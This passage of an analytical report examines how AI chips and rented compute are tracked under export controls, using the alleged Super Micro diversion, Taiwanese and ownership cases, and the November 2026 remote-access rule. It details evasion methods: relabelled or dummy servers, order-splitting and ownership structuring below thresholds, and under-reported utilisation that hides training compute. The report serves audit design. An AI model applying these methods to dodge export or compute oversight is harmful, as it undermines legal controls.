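| Present: 6,000 B200s and 4,000 A100s | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| **Residual** | **0** | **8,000** |

The number of chips is the same, but more than a third of the computing power is gone. The right-hand column shows this loss only if someone checks what the chips are, because an auditor who multiplies the number of B200 labels by 2.3 will get 23,000 both times.

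Measuring speed would expose the swap. A job that divides perfectly across the whole site would take about 53% longer than it would on the declared chips. Bad software or a slow network could also cause some of that delay, so it is better to test chips one at a time. A B200 is more than seven times as fast as an A100, a difference that poor configuration is unlikely to cause.

Counting in H100-equivalents can also hide a swap. If 1,000 B200s leave and 2,300 H100s arrive, the total computing power is unchanged, but there are 1,300 more chips. A separate balance for each chip model reveals both swaps.

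### The Super Micro case

The largest known allegation of relabelling involves Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people associated with it: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, director and senior vice president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who managed sales in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The company is not a defendant (Supermicro, *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office*, 2026).

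In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang directed executives at a South-East Asian firm, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers meant for customers in China. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them through its facilities in Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. False documents listed Company-1 as the end user.

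Company-1's books would have shown the servers arriving and never leaving, so an inspector would expect to find them in its warehouses. Prosecutors say the defendants staged thousands of non-working replicas, setting some up in a rented warehouse for an audit by Super Micro's compliance staff in August 2025 and later reusing some of them for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. The reuse suggests that the audit had not exposed them.

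Before the government inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, then attached them to the dummies and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the work. Counting the stickers would have produced a residual of zero, despite two undeclared conversions in the species balance. Real servers lost their labels and left as unmarked freight, and replicas entered the ledger as servers.

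The defendants allegedly corrupted other records as well. As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance team put some shipments on hold and began audits. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) summarises the indictment, which alleges that Chang arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. An auditor could have tested the leases by asking the landlords, or by asking how much electricity the supposed sites used.

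Justice Department prosecutors attach a figure to only one diversion, of at least $510 million of servers between late April and mid-May 2025. Press reports often say that $2.5 billion of servers were diverted, but that is about the value of the servers Company-1 bought in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors also allege that "massive quantities" went to China over the whole period, so the true figure is probably well above $510 million.

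The difference affects estimates of smuggling. Epoch AI counts the case as 141,000 H100-equivalents and assumes that between half and all of them reached China. The $510 million is about a fifth of the purchases, or roughly 29,000 H100-equivalents at the same value per chip. If the servers cost as much as those in the Hong Kong case, the $510 million would represent about 1,600 servers in three weeks.

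### What the courts have settled so far

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). A judge will sentence Sun in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not establish how many servers reached China or prove the charges against Liaw and Chang.

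The court postponed Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer revealed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena, according to *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026). An investigation led by the company's independent directors found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme or that the company had sold controlled products to banned buyers. The second finding is compatible with the indictment, in which the buyer on paper was Company-1.

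An earlier internal review shows how little paperwork can reveal. In 2024, a Super Micro director examined 11 export transactions and found no sign that anyone at the company was evading export controls. Gerut points out that the alleged scheme was already under way at the time, judging by the dates in the court records.

### Where the item is

Companies and governments often approve a sale based on where the buyer promises to install the hardware. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged eight people with breach of trust and document forgery in a case involving 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. They charged a ninth person in a related case. According to the Taipei Times (2026), false end-user documents stated that the servers would be installed at a rented facility in Taiwan.

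Prosecutors say 74 of the servers reached China. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) gives the routes:

| Alleged route | Servers |
|---|---:|
| Through Indonesia to China | 50 |
| Directly to China | 16 |
| Through Japan and Hong Kong to China | 8 |
| Stopped before leaving Taiwan | 56 |
| **Total** | **130** |

Customs officers stopped the last 56 servers after they "detected irregularities", according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). An auditor who relied on the installation documents would have recorded 130 servers at the Taiwanese site and found nothing wrong, but an auditor who visited after the exports would have found at most 56 there.

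Company staff had to check a customer's site in person if the customer bought more than eight high-end servers, according to the prosecutors' document, as reported by ABC News. But the accused include two Super Micro employees and an Nvidia manager, whom prosecutors describe as the "key figure" who authorised the release of the chips. Nvidia says it will work with the authorities to resolve the allegations, and Super Micro says the arrests resulted from its own cooperation with the authorities.

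Even if everyone is honest about the visits, a buyer could get around the threshold of eight by splitting an order for 130 servers into 17 orders of eight or fewer, none of which would require a check on its own. To catch this, suppliers would have to add up all the orders from each customer, which requires knowing when two customers are really the same.

### Whose item it is

An ownership label can mislead even if every document is accurate. In November 2026, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reported that two of Nvidia's California customers, RiCloud AI and Aivres, have Chinese owners. The US government accuses neither company of wrongdoing, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026).

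RiCloud AI's parent is headquartered in Shenzhen and listed on the Hong Kong stock market. Nvidia's filings nevertheless classify sales to RiCloud as domestic US sales, according to *CBS Investigation* (Faisal, 2026). RiCloud became an Nvidia partner about ten weeks after it was incorporated. It later agreed to lease 300 B300 servers to a Taiwanese company previously known for importing whisky, for $120 million. That company earned only $609,000 in profit the previous year, according to *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners* (Deutscher, 2026), so the lease is worth almost 200 years of its profits. The Taiwanese company may have outside funding or customers of its own, but an auditor should ask who they are.

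Aivres used to be called Inspur, the name of its Chinese parent. The United States blacklisted the parent in March 2023, but not Aivres, which remains in the top tier of Nvidia's partner programme. Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to South-East Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, including about $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips, according to a New York Times analysis of trade records cited by Faisal. Asia Times reports that the newspaper found the servers ultimately served Chinese customers.

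A chip ledger can still balance through all of this. Nvidia's sale to a Californian firm is a domestic shipment, which cancels out of the US total. If the firm then exports the chips and declares them, the US stock falls by the number exported and the receiving country's stock rises by the same number. A Chinese parent company controls the chips' owner throughout, but only a ledger with a category for the ultimate owner would show it.

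Misclassifying a sale as domestic could also raise an exporter's limit for China. Under the January 2026 rule, an exporter's shipments of an eligible chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of its shipments to customers for use in the United States. If an exporter wrongly counted 10,000 H200s bound for Malaysia as chips for American use, its limit would rise by 5,000. The rule refers to where the customer will use the chips, so a Californian billing address isn't enough to count them as domestic.

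In December, CBS News published a second investigation, *Nvidia "core" partner is part-owned by China, has links to its military* (2026), about VSTECS, a distributor based in Hong Kong. Faisal (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Key Southeast Asia Partner Is Part-Owned by China, CBS Investigation Finds* that four VSTECS subsidiaries are Nvidia partners that distribute chips in Indonesia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand. Eternal Asia, a logistics company controlled by the Chinese state, owns shares in VSTECS. VSTECS has not been accused of illegal exports, and its stock-exchange filings disclose the connection.

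Eternal Asia has only a minority stake in VSTECS, but it claims "significant influence" in its annual report because it has representatives on the VSTECS board. Whether VSTECS counts as Chinese-owned therefore depends on the test. Suppose a state owns 60% of one firm, which owns 40% of a second. Multiplying the shares gives the state 24% of the second firm. A rule based on majority control would classify the second firm as private, while a rule based on influence might not. Buyers can arrange their shareholdings to stay just below the rule's threshold.

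Some alleged smugglers instead name another company as the owner. The group that tried to buy 750 servers for $170 million listed Thai companies as the purchasers, according to the complaint described by The Daily Signal. Six hundred of the servers contained restricted chips. Nvidia and Super Micro both alerted law enforcement.

One gap in the ownership rules had allowed foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies to buy Blackwell chips without a licence, according to Chris McGuire, a former State Department official cited in Freifeld's report for Reuters. New US guidance addressed the gap but did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had. An auditor would need to move those chips into a new category from the date of the guidance, which would be possible only if someone had recorded who owned the buyers.

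### Tying the label to the chip

A smuggler can peel off a sticker, but the secret key stored in a chip's hardware is much harder to remove. If the manufacturer keeps a list linking each key to a model and serial number, an inspector can use one signed reply from the chip to look up both. A replica can't produce a signed reply, and an A100 can't pass as a B200 unless someone has extracted a B200's key.

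The inspector has to power up the chip to do this, which is awkward when hundreds of servers are in boxes. A broken chip can't respond, so the auditor needs a rule for chips that don't respond. The safest rule is to leave them out of the count until the owner or manufacturer can prove what they are.

Inspectors can test a random sample of machines instead of every one. If only a fifth of Company-1's servers had been dummies, 14 random tests would have had a 96% chance of finding at least one. Random sampling is little use with a friendly auditor like the one Chang allegedly arranged, so the inspectors should come from a different organisation and at short notice. Even then, the result applies only to the day of the visit.

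Ownership requires a different kind of check, because a chip is physically the same whoever owns it. An auditor can trace shareholders and directors through company registers and compare the size of an order with the buyer's income. Much of the evidence about RiCloud and VSTECS was already public, so the main improvement would be requiring suppliers to record every buyer's ultimate owner. Private companies with nominee shareholders would be much harder to trace. The auditor would also have to repeat the check, since a company's owners can change the day after it passes.

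Even together, these checks don't show who is using the chips. Inspectors could test all 300 servers in RiCloud's lease, find genuine B300s at the declared address, and trace the ownership of both companies, and still not know who was logging in to the servers.

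## Cloud access: compute that crosses the border while the chips stay put

A company in Shanghai can rent 10,000 H100s in Malaysia, log in over the internet and train a model on them. No chip crosses a border, so the chip ledgers of both countries are accurate and still balance. To find out how much compute Chinese companies use, an auditor needs a second ledger that tracks compute instead of chips.

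### Why compute has no conservation law

Unlike chips, compute can't be stored, so the operations an idle chip could have performed are lost. Compute is like electricity on a grid without batteries, where electricity has to be used as it is generated.

For a country with $n_k$ chips of model $k$, each with a top speed of $s_k$ operations per second, the compute produced in $T$ seconds is

$$P = T\sum_k u_k\, n_k\, s_k$$

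where $u_k$ is the utilisation, the share of their top speed that the chips achieve on average. A perfect chip ledger gives $n_k$, and manufacturers publish $s_k$, but $u_k$ can be anything from 0 to 1.

Compute can't be stored, so the storage term in the continuity equation is zero. The flow term is harder because operations happen inside a chip and don't travel. Only data crosses the border, with the customer's files and instructions going one way and the results going the other. The volume of data is a poor guide to the amount of compute. A one-line command can keep 10,000 chips busy for a month, while uploading a huge video archive for storage uses almost no compute. A meter on an undersea cable couldn't measure a flux of compute, so "exporting compute" is an accounting convention that assigns each operation to the customer who ordered it.

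### A balance for the use of compute

Let $C_{ij}$ be the compute that chips in country $i$ perform for users in country $j$. Adding up everything performed in country $j$ gives its production, $P_j$, and adding up everything performed for its residents, wherever the chips are, gives their use, $U_j$. Both totals include $C_{jj}$, the compute that residents use at home, so subtracting one from the other gives

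$$U_j = P_j + \sum_{i\neq j} C_{ij} - \sum_{i\neq j} C_{ji}$$

The compute that residents use equals the compute produced at home, plus the compute they rent from abroad, minus the compute rented to foreigners.

In an invented example, country A has 200,000 H100s, country B has 100,000, and all of them run at 70% of top speed. Compute is measured in H100-years, where one H100-year is the work one H100 does in a year at top speed.

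| | Used by A's residents | Used by B's residents | Total produced |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Produced in A | 130,000 | 10,000 | 140,000 |
| Produced in B | 50,000 | 20,000 | 70,000 |
| **Total used** | **180,000** | **30,000** | **210,000** |

A has twice as many chips as B, but its residents use six times as much compute. The chip ledger sets an upper limit on the right-hand column, since B's chips could not produce more than 100,000 H100-years, but it does not record how each row divides between users. If B's data centres cancelled every foreign contract and rented the chips to local companies, B's chip ledger would not change.

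Climate economists use a similar pair of accounts. Under the UN climate convention, countries report their territorial emissions, which are the greenhouse gases released inside their borders. Consumption-based accounts start from that figure, add the emissions from making a country's imports, and subtract those from making its exports. If a Chinese mill makes steel for a car sold in Germany, the emissions count as China's in the first account and Germany's in the second. Both accounts give the same world total, as the compute balance does, because one country's exports are another's imports.

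The carbon accounts have better data, though. Customs officers record the steel and the cars, so economists can estimate the emissions behind them from trade figures. Rented compute doesn't pass through customs, so there are no customs records from which to estimate it.

### Records that could fill the balance

Cloud companies' invoices are the most useful record. They usually show which chips a customer rented, how many, and for how long, so an auditor can calculate the capacity rented. Customers often pay for reserved chips whether or not they run them, so this capacity is an upper limit on the compute used. If a customer reserves 1,000 H100s for a year and runs them at 40% of top speed, the invoice shows 1,000 H100-years, but the customer used the equivalent of 400. The provider's monitoring data could give a closer estimate.

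An invoice is useful only if it names the real customer. In January 2024, the Biden administration proposed a know-your-customer rule, like those for banks, under which cloud companies would have to check who their customers are. Without such a rule, discovering who uses the compute depends on luck and patience. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* recounts that Shenzhen University used A100s and H100s through Amazon's cloud service, which became known only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents.

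The United States already requires exporters who sell H200s to China under the January 2026 policy to list any intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. But that policy applies to chips shipped to China, so the lists would not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia.

Network logs show the internet address from which a customer connects, but this is weak evidence of location, because an engineer in Shanghai can connect through a relay in Tokyo and appear to be in Japan. Similarly, if a cloud company rents 5,000 chips to a reseller, its records list the reseller as the customer, and only the reseller knows who the users are. An auditor could treat each company as a node, as in the network of chip ledgers, and check that the chip-hours a reseller buys equal those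 it uses, resells or leaves idle.

Official statistics on trade in services are a poor substitute. They record sales between residents of different countries, based mostly on company surveys, and usually group cloud computing with software and IT consulting. They also report sales in money, so converting them to compute requires knowing the rental price. A billion dollars rents about 57,000 H100s for a year at $2 an hour per chip, but half as many at $4.

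The residence rule creates a larger error. If a Chinese company's Singaporean subsidiary rents chips from a Singaporean data centre, the sale is domestic and doesn't appear in trade figures. If the subsidiary rents from a data centre in Malaysia, the statistics show a Malaysian export to Singapore. The statistics don't show a Chinese import in either case.

### How much Chinese companies rent abroad

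Cloud companies have much of the data needed to measure how much compute crosses the border, but they don't publish it. Aqib Zakaria, who estimated China's compute in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, asked all four major American providers what share of their compute served companies based in China, and none would tell him.

Zakaria instead simulated the total from reports of individual projects. The simulation drew a size at random for each known cluster, using narrow ranges where reporters had confirmed the number of chips and wide ones elsewhere. The largest uncertainty was a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle operates for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Zakaria also included projects by Tencent and Alibaba in South-East Asia, rentals from American, European and other Asian data centres, and a multiplier for rentals that nobody has discovered. The results, in H100-equivalents,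 were:

| Source of China's compute | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---:|---:|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** |

Remote access is the largest source, at 36% of the total. These figures measure the capacity Chinese companies can access, but the companies could use less than that because other customers may share some of it.

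Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, instead estimated how much compute China's AI companies need for their workloads and arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents as well. This supports the total but provides little evidence about the split between chips in China and chips rented abroad. Chinese companies could run the same workloads if they rented half a million fewer chips abroad and had half a million more at home.

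*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) puts the amount between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper bound starts with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves 16 million, and subtracting the capacity that American AI developers use leaves 11 million. A further adjustment for smaller buyers leaves about 9 million available to rent. The lower bound is the amount that reports say Chinese companies rent. King thinks the true figure is near the lower bound, because reaching the upper bound would require Chinese companies to rent nearly everything on the market.

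More recently, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated remote access at 1 million of the 4.6 million H100-equivalents available to China in 2026, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). It expected remote access to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, but made this forecast before the United States restricted such rentals.

Grunewald estimated in November 2026 that smuggled and remotely used chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Zakaria's central figures give a share of 52%. If legal imports and domestic production stay at their central values, the share is 37% with the low figures for smuggling and remote access, and 70% with the high ones.

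Other combinations of estimates also give widely different shares. The share rises to 58% with Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents and its implied 1.2 million from legal imports and domestic production. Adding the same 660,000 to the Institute for Progress's 1 million remote H100-equivalents gives 36% of the institute's larger total. "Almost half" is a reasonable middle figure, but the evidence is also consistent with a third or well over half.

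Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because signals take time to travel between China and the data centre. This objection seems weak, because during training the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the data centre. The customer only has to send instructions and training data and collect the results. A reader of the article suggested a more likely obstacle, China's own restrictions on sending user data abroad.

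### The November 2026 rule

For years, US export law didn't treat renting compute as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took this position in an advisory opinion in January 2009 and repeated it in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent thousands of H100s without the licence it needed to buy one.

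By August 2026, BIS was mapping how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips overseas, after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that in early November, Nvidia told its cloud partners abroad to earn at least 51% of their revenue from non-Chinese customers. Because this limits only the share of revenue from Chinese customers, the number of chips they rent can still grow. A provider with 100,000 chips could rent about 49,000 to Chinese companies at equal prices, and twice that many if it doubled in size. *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Chinese AI companies were meanwhile hurrying to book capacity before the US government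 acted.

The government acted within days. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it applied at once, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

Anyone who exports or re-exports advanced AI chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "a significant volume of computing power" to certain companies. The rule applies when those companies, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargo list has more than 20 countries, including China, Iran and North Korea, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). BIS will decide each application case by case.

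"Significant" means access to chips with an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) above 12,000,000, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The H100 has the same computing speed as the H200, and therefore the same TPP of 15,832, so the threshold in chips is

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832} \approx 757.96$$

A data centre can provide up to 757 H100s without exceeding the limit. The conversion from TPP to H100s matches an earlier one in Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), where 790 million TPP equals roughly 50,000 H100s, or 15,800 TPP each. For the faster B200, the limit is about 330 chips, which would fill fewer than five large racks.

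This is far below what the largest models need. Dividing the threshold by 16 bits gives $7.5\times10^{17}$ operations per second. Training Grok 4 at that speed would take about 21 years.

To stop customers from staying below the limit by renting from several places, the rule counts "linked data centers" together if they share resources and balance workloads over a network as if they were one site. It would be harder to catch a company that rented 750 H100s from each of 20 unconnected providers, for a total of 15,000. But splitting could not easily hide the whole market, because Chinese companies would need more than 1,350 unconnected sites to keep all of Zakaria's 1,026,000 H100-equivalents below the limit.

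The rule also applies if an operator imports chips for local companies and later offers more than the threshold to a Chinese company. Someone in the transaction then needs a licence. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

Commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that a person sees online, are exempt. Operators must use the chips only for this purpose and report to the government, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). An inspector can't tell from an invoice whether a customer has used the chips only for recommendations, because the same chips could run a recommender in the morning and train a language model in the afternoon. The inspector would need evidence of what the chips computed.

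The same rule created the new licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the required reports are made. An American cloud company does not need a licence under this provision to import a rack into Johor, but a Malaysian competitor there does.

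### From territory to headquarters

The chip ledger's boundary is a line on a map. The balance for compute use has a different boundary, since it counts residents wherever their chips are. The November rule uses neither for the companies it restricts, but asks where the user's ultimate parent has its headquarters. The same hour of computing can belong to a different country under each method:

| Chips in | User | By location of chips | By residence of user | By headquarters |
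|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Shanghai company | Malaysia | China | China |
| Malaysia | Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company | Malaysia | Singapore | China |
| Malaysia | Shanghai office of an American company | Malaysia | China | United States |
| United States | Shanghai company | United States | China | China |

US controls on buying chips already used the headquarters test, and lawyers see the mid-2026 guidance on foreign subsidiaries more as a clarification than a new restriction (Liu, 2026, *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*). The November rule extends the test from the chips' owners to their users.

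The compute balance still works with the new boundary if we replace "residents" with "companies with a parent in country $j$". Subsidiaries then count towards their parent's country, which closes the gap that trade statistics leave. But owners are easier to hide than data centres, even though the rule requires exporters and data centres to investigate direct and indirect ownership.

The last row of the table shows a gap in the rule itself. The rule requires a licence for exporting chips or transferring them abroad, but not for an ordinary sale to a data centre in Texas. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags* that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

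Before the rule, Carnegie Endowment (2026) warned that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese firms to rent from American ones. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives has passed, would let BIS regulate both. Cloud companies would then have to verify their buyers and end users.

### Arguments over the rule

The main argument for the rule is consistency, since requiring a licence to sell a chip achieves little if the same buyer can rent it instead. In its announcement, BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to align protections for remote access with the existing controls on shipments.

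The rule should also give the US government new information, because data centres that apply for licences will have to tell it about customers whose use nobody outside the industry could previously count. If most large providers comply, their applications could replace some of the guesswork in Zakaria's simulation. The records still won't cover anything below the threshold, and they will be least complete for operators who ignore the rule.

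Cloud companies object to the cost. Foreign providers had already complained about Nvidia's 51% requirement, and one told Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, "It will definitely hurt business". According to Nanos and colleagues, after the rule took effect Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and banks suspended loans for related projects. Their research firm, SemiAnalysis, has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The licences for the five countries, which affect customers with no connection to China, may have caused some of this disruption.

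The law firm Morrison Foerster has raised narrower objections. It calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals significant but contestable, and suggests that companies comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. An operator with several sites may have to keep the compute it rents to Chinese companies separate from the rest. The firm advises companies that the rule affects, so it has reason to look for weak points, but its concern about linked sites seems fair. Most large clouds balance work between data centres, and how BIS adds up those sites could decide whether modest Chinese contracts spread across several of them need a licence.

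Jensen Huang and others argue more broadly that the rule will backfire, because tighter controls push China towards making its own chips and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American ones. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* tests this by comparing the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. With strict enforcement against remote access and smuggling, and no more H200 licences, the US advantage in 2027 would be 12-fold instead of 6-fold. By 2030 it would be 17-fold if China's chip production grew slowly, but only 5-fold if production grew quickly.

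The projection supports the case for enforcement in the short term. It doesn't show how much the November rule would achieve alone, because the scenario combines three policies. It also only partly answers Huang's objection. The result in 2030 depends mostly on whether China can expand its own production, and stricter controls might speed up that expansion.

Rhodium Group also considers a compromise in which Chinese companies could rent American compute, but only from large American cloud providers. The US advantage would fall from a peak of 7-fold in 2027 to between 3-fold and 5-fold by 2030. This would be the easiest policy to audit, because a few large companies would hold nearly all the records. It would also give Chinese developers much more compute.

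### Trained models and their outputs

A customer who trains a model on rented chips wants to keep the result, a file of numbers called the model's weights. A trillion weights at one byte each fill one terabyte, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can carry across a border in about 13 minutes. The file would be the same size whether training took $10^{24}$ operations or $10^{26}$, so an inspector who saw it pass could not tell how much compute went into it.

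Weights also break the continuity equation in a way that neither chips nor compute do. Exporting a chip leaves a country with one fewer, but a company that sends its weights abroad still has them, and the recipient can make a thousand more copies. An auditor counting copies could therefore never detect a theft from a shortage.

In January 2025, the Biden administration created ECCN 4E091, a control category for the weights of some advanced models, as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. The November 2026 rule removed it, along with most of the Diffusion Rule. BIS says it never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so the removal probably changed little in practice. According to PolicyRisk, some limits on transferring weights remain among the conditions for selling H200s to China.

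Once a developer publishes a model's weights, cloud companies in any country can run it. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that America's lead in chips and cloud services therefore helps Chinese models spread. If an American company runs a Chinese model on American chips for American customers, the compute-use balance correctly shows no foreign use. But the customers still benefit from the Chinese developer's training, which may have used chips in a third country.

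A model's answers can also carry the benefit of its training. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one. According to ServerNews, the Institute for Progress considers distillation a key reason why the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind American ones, even though the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training. China rejects US accusations that its developers use distillation aggressively and maliciously. If a Chinese developer buys a million answers from an American model, the balance counts the operations that produced those answers as rented to China, but leaves the far larger number that trained the model in the American developer's account.

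## Checking declared training compute against the chips that could have produced it

Inspectors can't count the operations in a training run afterwards, but they can check whether the developer's chips could have performed them.

### From a chip count to a number of operations

For $n$ chips of a single model, with a top speed of $s$ operations per second and utilisation $u$, the formula for a country's compute reduces to

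$$C = n\,s\,u\,T$$

operations in $T$ seconds. An H100's top speed is about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. Suppose 50,000 H100s are missing from a chip ledger, and someone trains a model on them at 40% utilisation. Together they perform

$$50{,}000 \times 9.89\times10^{14} \times 0.4 \approx 2.0\times10^{19}$$

operations per second, so they pass $10^{25}$ in about 6 days and $10^{26}$ in about 59 days.

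A false utilisation figure can hide as much work as missing chips. Suppose a declared site has 100,000 H100s, and its owner reports an average utilisation of 35% when the true figure is 40%. Over a year, the difference comes to

$$100{,}000 \times 9.89\times10^{14} \times 0.05 \times 3.15\times10^{7} \approx 1.6\times10^{26}$$

operations. That is as much as 12,500 undeclared H100s could do in a year at 40%, but inspectors who counted the chips at this site would find every one of them.

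An H100 is about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so a developer who trained at 8 bits with the same utilisation could pass $10^{25}$ operations in 3 days instead of 6. A cautious auditor would use the higher speed unless the developer can show which format it used.

### Legal thresholds

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Its developer then has extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both use a threshold of $10^{26}$. The five-point error in the example would hide a training run 16 times the EU threshold and 1.6 times the threshold in the two state laws.

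SB 53 counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, so the total can come from many jobs over many months. An auditor who checked only the largest job could miss a model that crossed the threshold through later fine-tuning.

Ansari points out that the EU relies on the compute figures developers report and has no independent technical way to check them. That may be enough for companies that fear fines and leaks, but it would be a weak basis for a treaty between rival governments, each of which would suspect the other of helping its companies cheat.

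### Balancing the books of a declared site

Inside a declared site, it is easier to start with time than with operations. Every chip-hour must go to declared training, declared use for customers, idle time or something the owner has not declared:

$$H = H_{\text{training}} + H_{\text{customers}} + H_{\text{idle}} + H_{\text{undeclared}}$$

Baker and colleagues call this kind of check compute accounting. They suggest that electricity meters on the servers could show when the chips are active, so the auditor would not have to rely on the owner's report of idle time. The auditor converts a declared training run into chip-hours by dividing the run's total operations by the number a chip performs in an hour at the assumed utilisation.

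For example, 100,000 H100s provide 876 million chip-hours a year. Suppose the owner declares training runs that total $5\times10^{26}$ operations. The result depends on how efficiently the chips did this work:

| Million chip-hours | Training at 40% utilisation | Training at 45% utilisation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Available | 876 | 876 |
| Declared training | 351 | 312 |
| Declared use for customers | 300 | 300 |
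| Idle | 225 | 225 |
| **Unexplained** | **0** | **39** |

At 45% utilisation, 39 million chip-hours are enough for another $6\times10^{25}$ operations, or six times the European threshold.

The auditor doesn't know which column is correct. Baker and colleagues would assume a utilisation near the best that anyone can achieve, so that an owner can't hide work by being more efficient than it admits. But an honest owner that managed only 40% would then seem to have 39 million unexplained chip-hours. They propose basing the assumption on what is achievable in practice, and giving less efficient owners technical help to reach it. Some error will remain, because utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the type of work, the hardware and the programming.

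The owner's engineers usually know the true figure. Baker and colleagues suggest that relevant staff regularly visit an office the inspectors control, where the staff can compare the declaration with what they know. If every visit lasts the same amount of time, the employer can't tell who reported a problem.

Another method is to estimate the operations from electricity use. If the chips draw power $P(t)$ and perform $\eta(t)$ operations per joule, the total is

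$$C = \int_{t_0}^{t_1} P(t)\,\eta(t)\,dt$$

This avoids guessing the utilisation, but $\eta$ varies with the number format, the amount of memory traffic, the clock speed and the temperature. Training software also often recalculates intermediate results, because this can be faster than fetching them from memory. Suppose an owner says its chips perform four operations for every three the model needs. If the chips actually recalculated nothing, a quarter of the measured operations would be available for secret work. Inspectors could forbid recalculation, but Baker and colleagues expect this to make training substantially less efficient.

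### Re-running pieces of the declared work

So far we have assumed that the declared jobs really took place. An owner with 39 million chip-hours to explain could simply invent a training run. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed an early design for detecting this:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a copy of the model weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and regular snapshots of the whole model, called checkpoints.
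3. Inspectors choose chips at random and check that training from the transcript reproduces the saved weights.
4. Governments track new chips from the factory, so that nobody can build up an unmonitored supply.

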